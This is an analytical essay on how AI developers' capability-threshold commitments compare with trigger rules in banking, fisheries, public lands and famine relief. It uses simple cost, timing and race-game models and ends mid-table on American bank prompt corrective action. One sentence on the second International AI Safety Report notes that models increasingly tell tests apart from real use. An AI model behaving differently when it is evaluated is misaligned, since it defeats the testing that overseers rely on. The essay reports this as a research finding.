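# What AI capability commitments can learn from trigger regimes in other fields

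## Trigger regimes and the AI commitments modelled on them

A trigger regime is a rule that sets in advance how to respond when an indicator reaches a stated point. Bank supervisors, fisheries managers, nuclear regulators and famine relief agencies work under such rules. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written similar rules for themselves, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model shows some dangerous ability. The AI rules are about three years old, so people writing them can learn from the older regimes' much longer records.

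Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. Turning that promise into a working rule means specifying six things. The developer cannot wait for an attack, so it needs an *indicator*, the quantity it measures in place of the risk. This might be the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous lab work when the model advises them. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the promise takes effect. The *determination* is the formal finding that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, which is hard to make when test results are mixed. The *response* is what the developer must then do, such as filter the model's answers and tighten security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The *default*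 is whether the release goes ahead or waits if nobody decides. The *enforcer* is whoever can make the developer keep its promise when it would rather not.

None of the six is unique to AI. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, studied triggers in plans for American public lands and wildlife, where an agency commits in advance to a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. People who commented on those plans wanted to know who had set the trigger points and where, who did the monitoring, what exactly would follow, and how anyone would enforce it. Across six cases, Schultz and Nie found that the triggers could be enforced only to a limited extent, and they judged where to set the trigger to be the hardest question.

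Part of the trouble is that an indicator is different from the danger it is meant to track. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, and that a usable threshold is a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. The early legal thresholds for AI made this compromise by counting the computing operations used in training, which are easy to count but are not themselves the danger. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

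### How if-then commitments arose

The idea of tying safeguards to measured capability came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic, an AI developer, published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay release whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment.

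A week after Anthropic's policy came the general statement, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asks a developer to specify:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections, meaning the safeguards needed to contain the risk
- evaluation, meaning the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause
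- accountability, meaning how outsiders can check all this and how the policy itself may change

Of the six parts of a trigger regime, the list handles the indicator, threshold and response well, but it has no enforcer. Accountability here means that outsiders can notice a breach, which does not by itself stop one. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

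The term "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper called for government policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches capability milestones, tightening if progress is fast and relaxing if it slows. Companies were to make if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, until such regulation was complete. The main proposal had both a default and an enforcer, while the company commitments, which developers adopted first, were meant as a stopgap.

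Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, set it out more fully in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An if-then commitment says that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and deployment or development must be delayed if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire if it can advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance (greater than 10 percent, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even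 keep the model. Karnofsky does allow early voluntary commitments an escape clause for cases where a rival outside the arrangement is about to build something more capable.

Three months later Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts
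- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
- making professional persuasion far more effective per dollar spent
- automating AI research itself, or dramatically accelerating it

To qualify, a capability had to connect to a plausible threat, call for safeguards that are hard to build, and look as if it might arrive fairly soon. It also had to carry a non-trivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Finally, it had to be specific enough to guide a "limit eval", Karnofsky's term for the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. An example is having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their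 own thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, and he acknowledged that his own damage estimates were rough.

The format spread quickly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, of which nine contain capability thresholds, the part that serves as the trigger, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Legislators and regulators then adopted the format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable tiers of risk.

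### The case for borrowing, and a warning

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had already suggested taking inspiration from other safety-critical technologies while keeping in mind what is unusual about AI. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's comparison for the Centre for Future Generations, covers nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In these industries, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer must then show that the product is safe enough, usually by testing for predefined conditions, and inspectors return to check. In Özcan's account, AI has no compulsory ongoing oversight, and both the conditions and the actions that may or may not follow are loosely defined.

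AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) also favours borrowing, but from different fields. It matches four traits of AI risk to one field each: finance because AI risk changes fast, cybersecurity because it often involves an adversary, enterprise risk management because it is broad, and environmental assessment because the harm falls on society and not just on the company. It considers nuclear power, one of Özcan's four fields, a poor model because reactor technology changes slowly.

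This disagreement seems to come from judging all of an industry's practices together. Reactors change slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that the AI industry could copy a numerical limit that engineers had decades to settle, but not much of a reason to doubt the value of an outside inspector. The practices AI Frontiers recommends, such as committees of risk owners and paired internal and external audits, are mostly not triggers, and the article gives no evidence of how well they have worked in the fields they come from.

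Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns against reading the AI frameworks as if they were mature risk management at all. American nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core. Drug regulators look at effects on health indicators chosen in advance. For AI-assisted weapons there were no past incidents to count and, when Karnofsky wrote, no models that clearly posed the risk. He describes if-then commitments as a sort of minimum viable product, the software trade's term for a rough first version that a company releases in order to learn from it. Waiting for rigour could take decades, on his view, and critics would do better to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and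 has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

A rule set in advance is useful largely because it is awkward to change when it becomes inconvenient. Constant revision takes away some of that usefulness, a problem the article does not address. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some of those revisions may be the learning that Karnofsky hoped for, but we cannot tell from the count alone. Schultz and Nie found the same problem among American land agencies, some of which embraced "adaptive" management more for the discretion it gave them than for the learning.

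### What it takes for a lesson to transfer

A rule's success in banking is not by itself a reason to expect it to work in AI. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011) separates the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. Even an ideal randomised trial supports only the first claim. To predict that the treatment will work here, one also needs a reason to think it has a stable power to produce the effect, and evidence that the necessary helping factors are present and that nothing overwhelms them. A magnet, for example, lifts only metal things, and only if they are not too heavy. Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) reduces this to two conditions. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and the new place must have a complete set of the supporting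 factors.

Which factors matter depends on the mechanism. Hardie (2012) uses security cameras as an example. If the cameras work by leading to arrests, enough police must be close by to make an arrest likely. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage.

Williams (2017), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, turns this into a procedure called mechanism mapping. An analyst lists the steps by which the policy is supposed to work, what must be true for each step to happen, and what is actually true in the new setting. The standard illustration is a nutrition programme that succeeded in Tamil Nadu by giving mothers extra food and advice. Its organisers copied it in rural Bangladesh, where mothers learned as intended but malnutrition did not fall. In Tamil Nadu mothers usually decided who ate what, whereas in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping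 and mothers-in-law controlled the food. The many other differences between the two places did no harm because none of them stopped a step from happening.

To judge whether a trigger from another field would work for AI, one can ask why it is supposed to work there and whether the same conditions hold for AI. Under one kind of banking rule, for example, a supervisor must restrict a bank once its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below a set share of its assets. The rule is supposed to work because the ratio falls before the bank fails, someone other than the bank's managers can check the figure, and the supervisor has to act. The corresponding questions for AI are whether any test result gives warning before the danger arrives, whether an outsider can check it, and whether anybody has a duty to act on it.

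A policy may still work in a setting that lacks one of the conditions it relied on, if something else can serve the same purpose. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and concluded that decisions based on such tests need large safety margins. A large margin would partly make up for the lack of a precise test. But Williams points out that the more one adapts a policy to its new setting, the less the evidence from the old setting applies to it.

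### Five suspected differences

Five features of AI could break a link in a trigger regime, and the first is immature measurement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

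Developers also mostly judge themselves. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the laboratories design the commitments, choose the criteria and revise both unilaterally. When one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, and no outside mechanism steps in if a laboratory's own governance fails. Two models from April 2026, compared in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), show how self-designed commitments can differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as "High" under its framework and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so it relied on judgement to decide how to handle the more capable model.

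Finally, AI Frontiers notes that releasing a new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. Safeguards such as strong security for model weights also take a long time to build.

| Suspected difference | Condition that AI may lack | Part of the regime under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Immature measurement | A quantity that tracks the risk and on which different testers would agree | Indicator and threshold |
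| Self-assessment | A finding by someone with nothing to lose from it | Determination |
| Racing | A response that a developer can afford while its rivals carry on | Response |
| No outside enforcer | A body that can compel the response, or whose silence stops a release | Enforcer and default |
| Fast change | Enough time between the crossing and the harm to test, decide and build safeguards | Threshold and response |

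These differences are "suspected" because other fields may share them. The land agencies that Schultz and Nie studied also made their own trigger commitments, and outsiders had trouble enforcing them.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Cartwright distinguishes methods that "clinch" a conclusion, proving it if their assumptions hold, from methods that only "vouch for" it by providing support. Most evidence on trigger regimes is of the second kind. Formal models can prove conclusions, but only about the model itself, so they are mainly useful for showing which conditions a mechanism depends on. Statistical studies of banks, public budgets and fish stocks can show whether a trigger changed outcomes in those fields. Case histories are weaker evidence of causation but better for identifying which step failed.

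On the AI side, experiments can test the indicator directly by measuring how much a model actually helps a novice. Experts can set a threshold where nobody has data, but they may be guessing. The record of what developers did as their models approached a threshold is the only direct evidence of if-then commitments in use, but it covers a few companies over three years, and those companies wrote much of it. Comparing the texts of frameworks shows what developers promised and how far the promises differ, but not whether they kept them. Trials of new institutions, such as placing outside evaluators inside a developer, can show whether an independent determination is workable before anyone makes it compulsory. The law shows who has the power to compel a response, but the statutes are so new that there is little enforcement history to indicate whether they will use it.

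## What formal models say about irreversible harm, fast change and competition

A trigger can be set at the wrong level or come too late for anyone to respond, and a developer that obeys it can lose the market to a rival that has no trigger. Simple arithmetic shows how each problem works and which facts it depends on. The costs and payoffs are invented, so the results show which way a trigger should move when an input changes, but not where any real trigger should be set.

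### Where the trigger belongs when harm is permanent

Suppose a safeguard costs C, and without it a model has probability p of causing a loss L. Assume for now that the safeguard removes the danger entirely. A developer that adopts it pays C for certain, while one that goes without it loses p × L on average. The safeguard is worth its cost when p × L exceeds C, so the trigger is a probability of C/L.

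If C is 1 and L is 10, the developer should act once the probability passes 10%. If L is 1,000, perhaps because the harm is irreversible, the trigger drops to 0.1%.

Testers could plausibly work with a 10% trigger. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time will fail 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight failures are fair evidence that the true rate is lower. With a 0.1% trigger, the same standard of evidence requires about 3,000 straight failures. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each had ten tries at the simulated cyberattack, and a model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of about 26%.

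Even 3,000 clean trials would only establish the success rate on the test. The p in the rule is the chance that the model leads to a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one, what they could do without the model, and what else might stop them. Nobody can run trials to measure that chance, so two forecasters could see the same test results and put p at 0.1% and at zero.

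When the loss is very large, a developer that waits for a test to show danger will probably act too late. To avoid this, it would have to act unless it had good reason to think the danger was absent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) records that the company moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Such an argument can account for things that tests miss, but someone still has to judge whether it is sound.

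The rule's obvious weakness is that a large enough L justifies any response at any probability. But C varies too. If halting costs 100 and the loss is 1,000, the trigger for halting is back at 10%, while the trigger for a safeguard that costs 1 stays at 0.1%. This is a decent argument for a graduated response, with cheap steps early and expensive ones late.

Safeguards also rarely remove the whole danger. If a safeguard removes only a fraction r of it, the trigger rises to C/(r × L). Much of the argument about competition is about the size of r. A developer with four equally risky rivals removes at most a fifth of the danger by stopping alone, which raises a 0.1% trigger to at least 0.5%.

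### Waiting, and what a halt might cost

In the models described so far, the developer decides only once. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry considered decisions that can be postponed. They showed that if one choice is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind risk.

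Suppose again that the loss is 10, and that p is 5%. Releasing the model loses 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 that the developer would give up by never releasing it, so under the simple rule the developer releases it. Now suppose that a delay loses 0.2, and that research during the delay will reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The expected loss from waiting is the 0.2, plus a 5% chance of losing the remaining 0.8 because the model turns out to be dangerous and is never released. That comes to 0.24, less than half the expected loss from releasing now. With these numbers, the prospect of learning lowers the trigger from 10% to about 2.2%, above which waiting is better than releasing now.

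Delaying a release only helps if somebody learns something during the delay. The case for delay also depends on whether the release is irreversible. A company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it, although it cannot undo what users have already done. Once the company publishes the weights or a thief takes them, nobody can get them back, so the case for waiting is strongest there.

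Rivalry can eliminate the value of waiting. Standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it might end in catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this with a model of a race to move first, in which a failure ruins everyone. In the model, a country that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

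Halting may also be hard to reverse. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investors' momentum drives much of AI progress and would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for a very long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about such a promising technology. In the model, a 1% chance that a halt permanently forfeits benefits worth 1,000 raises its expected loss from 1 to 11, and the trigger from 0.1% to 1.1%. However, both writers are discussing a general halt to AI development, and a company that holds back one model for a few months runs much less of this risk.

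Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes having the ability to stop AI development from actually stopping it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, finds the case for "building the brakes" quite strong. Using them is harder, because international restraint could concentrate power, cede ground to authoritarian states, or create an overhang, in which progress accumulates during the restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports building brakes more directly than it supports a halt, because brakes leave open both continuing and stopping.

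### Which precedents guard against repairable harm

The precedent regimes differ a good deal in whether anyone can repair the harm they guard against.

| Harm | Can anyone repair it? | How the regime can learn where its trigger belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of an insured bank | Mostly, with money, since the insurer repays depositors up to a limit | Supervisors can study many failures and adjust |
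| Depletion of a fish stock | Often, over years, if catches fall soon enough | Managers can correct a generous limit, but slowly |
| Death in a famine | Not for the person who dies | Agencies can compare their response across many droughts |
| A pandemic started with an AI model's help | Not for the people who die | Nobody can afford a series of failures to learn from |

Lessons from other fields about where to set a threshold depend heavily on whether the harm can be repaired. A bank supervisor can tolerate some failures and tighten the capital ratio afterwards, and a slightly late trigger may be good enough if the deposit insurer can deal with the damage. An AI developer that copied this tolerance for a weapons threshold would do so without the insurance that makes it safe in banking. Lessons about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, or whether a response happens by default,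 depend much less on repair. For example, a manager with an interest in a good result may shade the figures in either field.

Famine relief shows that irreparable harm does not rule out learning. Relief agencies can improve because droughts recur and societies survive a badly handled one. Some AI harms may be similar. For example, one of Karnofsky's candidate tripwires, faster discovery of software vulnerabilities, could lead to many moderate-sized attacks, and companies can recover from most of those. His weapons tripwires are different, so it makes more sense to assess each AI capability threshold separately than to treat all AI risk as irreversible.

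### How early the trigger must come

Strong safeguards take months to build, and capability keeps growing in the meantime. If capability doubles every 4 months and the safeguards take 8 months, it will double twice before they are ready. The developer therefore has to start building them when its model is at a quarter of the dangerous level. In general, the trigger belongs at 1/2<sup>b/d</sup> of the dangerous level, where b is the building time and d is the doubling time.

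| Capability doubles every | Safeguards take 4 months | Safeguards take 8 months | Safeguards take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |

The outcome depends only on how long safeguards take to build relative to how long capabilities take to advance. Halving the building time helps exactly as much as halving the speed of progress, and a company has far more control over how fast it builds its own safeguards than over the speed of progress.

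A doubling time of four months is plausible. Anthropic explains its threshold for automated AI research with an example in which effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold in a year, doubling every 3.8 months. One way to reach the threshold is for the rate of progress to double, which in the example means 81-fold growth in a year, or a doubling every 1.9 months. A safeguard that takes eight months would then have to start at about a nineteenth of the dangerous level, rather than nearly a quarter. A trigger that leaves ample time today could therefore come much too late once AI speeds up AI research, which is when it would matter most.

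The interval between tests adds to the delay. A model can cross the trigger the day after a test, so a developer that tests every six months may have to allow for 14 months of growth instead of 8. In the four-month case, that lowers the trigger from 25% to about 9%. With tests every three months, it would be 15%. Anthropic went from testing every three months to every six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also required a test after any fourfold rise in effective compute.

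In the same revision, Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold with informal forecasts, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. At ninefold growth a year, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. If fourfold growth occurs before the next test, only a little over two months are left, which is too short for a safeguard that takes eight months. Anthropic was probably right that nobody knew the correct size, but if being late does much more harm than being early, that uncertainty is a reason for a larger buffer.

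The weak point in this model is the phrase "a quarter of the dangerous level". An AI model that scores 25% on a weapons-related test is not a quarter as dangerous as one that scores 100%, and may add no danger until it can manage the hardest step. A developer could instead express the lead in time, and start building when it expects to reach the dangerous level within eight months. That avoids having to convert test scores into levels of danger, but it requires a forecast. Either version would fail if capability jumped suddenly.

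A developer that is willing to stop needs less lead time. It can set its trigger just below the dangerous level and hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, accepting a delay in exchange for less early preparation. A developer that has given up its promise to pause, as Anthropic has, needs the early trigger more.

### A race between two developers

Stopping hurts a developer mainly because others may not stop. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pause or race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

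| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that winning a reckless race is worth less, so that each 4 becomes a 2. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses, so each developer will pause if it trusts the other to.

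Promises that depend on the rival's conduct can help even in the original game. Let each developer promise to pause for as long as the other does. If B cheats, A starts racing again and B ends up with 1 a month when it could have had 3. How well this works depends on how soon A notices. Over a twelve-month pause, keeping the promise earns 36. A developer that cheats from the start earns 4 a month until its rival notices and 1 a month after that, which comes to more than 36 if the rival takes longer than eight months to notice. (Close to a fixed end date cheating pays anyway, because there is too little time left for punishment, so a pause of this kind should have no fixed end.)

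*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, 2026) proves a similar result in a much richer model. Two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop their capabilities, at any speed from 0 to 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, below 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

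The outcome depends on the hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Two level firms then cannot keep permanently to the pace of safety. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between these two values, both are equilibria, and the firms may end up in either.

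With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader keeps to the pace of safety until its rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, it earns 0.3448. Slowing down alone earns the firm only about 1.5% less than racing, and it would earn more than racing if its rival slowed down too.

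Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models until release. In the middle range, pacing now survives only if the time between development and release is short enough, because otherwise a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten this lag. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that if firms monitor each other too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race to certain ruin, even though both are rational and each knows the other is.

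An older model gives nearly the opposite result on information. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest combined level of skill and corner-cutting wins, and only the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can raise the risk, as can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team winning. The risk also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

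The difference probably arises because the teams in Armstrong's model cannot respond to each other. A team in a one-time race that knows it is nearly level with a rival also knows that a little less safety might win. When the contest lasts for years, firms can use the same knowledge to catch each other cheating. AI development looks more like the long contest, since companies release new models every few months and can watch one another, though a sudden final leap would recreate the conditions in Armstrong's model.

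There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind tended to make less safe choices. This would be a concern if a rival pulled ahead during a pause. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risk in the game fell on individual players, with no shared disaster to avoid.

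Models also differ on how rivals respond when one firm makes a commitment alone. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too.

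Firms can also adopt a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to share very large profits from AI, so that each firm loses less if a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that when no developer has a clear lead, such clauses can in theory guarantee full safety and still leave every firm better off. Firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous.

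### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

The introduction to Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so a company that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. Anthropic argues that the least careful companies would then set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

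Part of Anthropic's argument is hard to dispute, since one developer among several can remove only its own share of the danger, which is the small r of the irreversibility model. The claim that rivals would carry on regardless is much less secure. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect rivals to slow down somewhat if the commitment were credible, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether they slow down depends on the hazard. The most advanced firm sets that hazard, so a pause by the leader reduces the danger immediately, while a pause by a follower doesn't reduce it until the follower would have taken the lead. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for a company in second place than for a clear leader.

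The case for racing depends mostly on the claim that the world needs careful developers at the frontier, and neither model includes that claim. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is the same whichever firm leads, and safety research advances at the same rate whether or not a firm pauses. The claim may well be true, but any developer that thinks well of itself can make it, and if A and B both do, both race. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes this sort of objection to plans in which the good companies accelerate to get there before the bad ones.

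Anthropic did not give up on conditional promises. Appendix A of its policy sets out three:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
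- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

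The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. They do not cover a model that could help someone make a weapon but has not passed that threshold. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear or strong, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

The promise about being in the lead resembles the slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up and then races again. It requires little sacrifice and gains some time. The promise about safe competitors would help a careful industry stay careful, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, because the evidence must cover all of them. Neither promise commits Anthropic to a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case the race model is about. For cases the appendix does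 not cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Having every developer adopt the same appendix would not help much either. If A and B are level and both unsafe, each is waiting for strong evidence that the other is safe, so both can keep racing without breaking a promise until one of them moves first.

### Irving, Alexander and the limited pause

In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition in which SURA's supporters believe safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, but have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. The fallback, Plan C, is for careful companies to build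 as long a lead as they can and use it for safety work, but a company that had already stopped would have no lead to use.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies with a plan he considers better. One frontier company would announce that it has stopped capability research, or at least its large training runs. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to safety and product work, and resume training if others did not follow.

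The payoff table gives a rough estimate of the possible loss. Suppose A and B are both racing and A pauses for one month. If B ignores the pause, A finishes the year with 11 instead of 12. If B joins after the first month, A finishes with 33. Pausing is worthwhile if A thinks B is more than about 5% likely to join. B has a reason to join because, after the first month, it would get 3 a month by joining and 1 by continuing to race. The required chance rises to 17% for a three-month pause and 50% for a six-month pause. It also depends heavily on whether A can catch up after a failed pause. If a failed pause halved A's payoff for the rest of the year, even a one-month pause would need a 24% chance.

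On these numbers, Alexander's argument is good against stopping indefinitely but fairly weak against a short pause by a company whose rivals might plausibly respond. A limited pause also provides the first move that Appendix A lacks. Mowshowitz suspects that reasonable versions of stopping would help even Plan C, but says it is unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative.

The two sides may be closer than the titles suggest. In a later reply, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies second. Irving disputes that a promise to pause if others do is easier to ask of a company than a pause, because the promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such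 evidence. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Appendix A and a smaller one for Irving's plan. Under that plan, the company can start its pause without knowing anything about its rivals, but it has to judge whether they have followed before it decides to resume.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Changing a 4 to a 2 in the payoff table turned a race that neither developer could leave into one that both would leave if they trusted each other. Game theory can't determine which number is right. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay that disputes the usual payoffs, lets readers set the probability of doom with a slider. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models when self-interested countries would accept a moratorium, lets each country either pause completely or race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are exact,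 but nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for a real AI company, and companies would act on their own beliefs about the hazard anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure to move fast comes from rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, harm that a developer causes but does not bear, and competition. Conditional promises mainly address competition and do little about harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that harm as a market failure in its own right, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to them. Two developers who trust each other completely might still agree on a pace that suits them both but is too fast for everyone else.

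## Statistical studies of triggers in banking, public budgets and fisheries

Banks, finance ministries and fishing fleets have worked under triggers long enough to leave thousands of records, whereas the payoffs in an AI race are guesses. Researchers can use these records to check whether a trigger was activated in time and whether anyone obeyed it. The records are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the trigger, because the rule usually applied to everyone in the field at once.

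### Prompt corrective action in American banks

Before 1991, American bank regulators had wide discretion over how to treat weak banks and preferred to work with them informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Its report, *Bank Supervision* (1991), found that in about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, and GAO judged that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases. Regulators chose which banks to be tough with, so toughness may not explain all of the improvement. GAO recommended a "tripwire system", and Congress passed one later that year.

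The system, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The table gives the main ratio as it stood in the 2008 crisis. Its denominator is risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Two other ratios can put a bank in a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No mandatory step |
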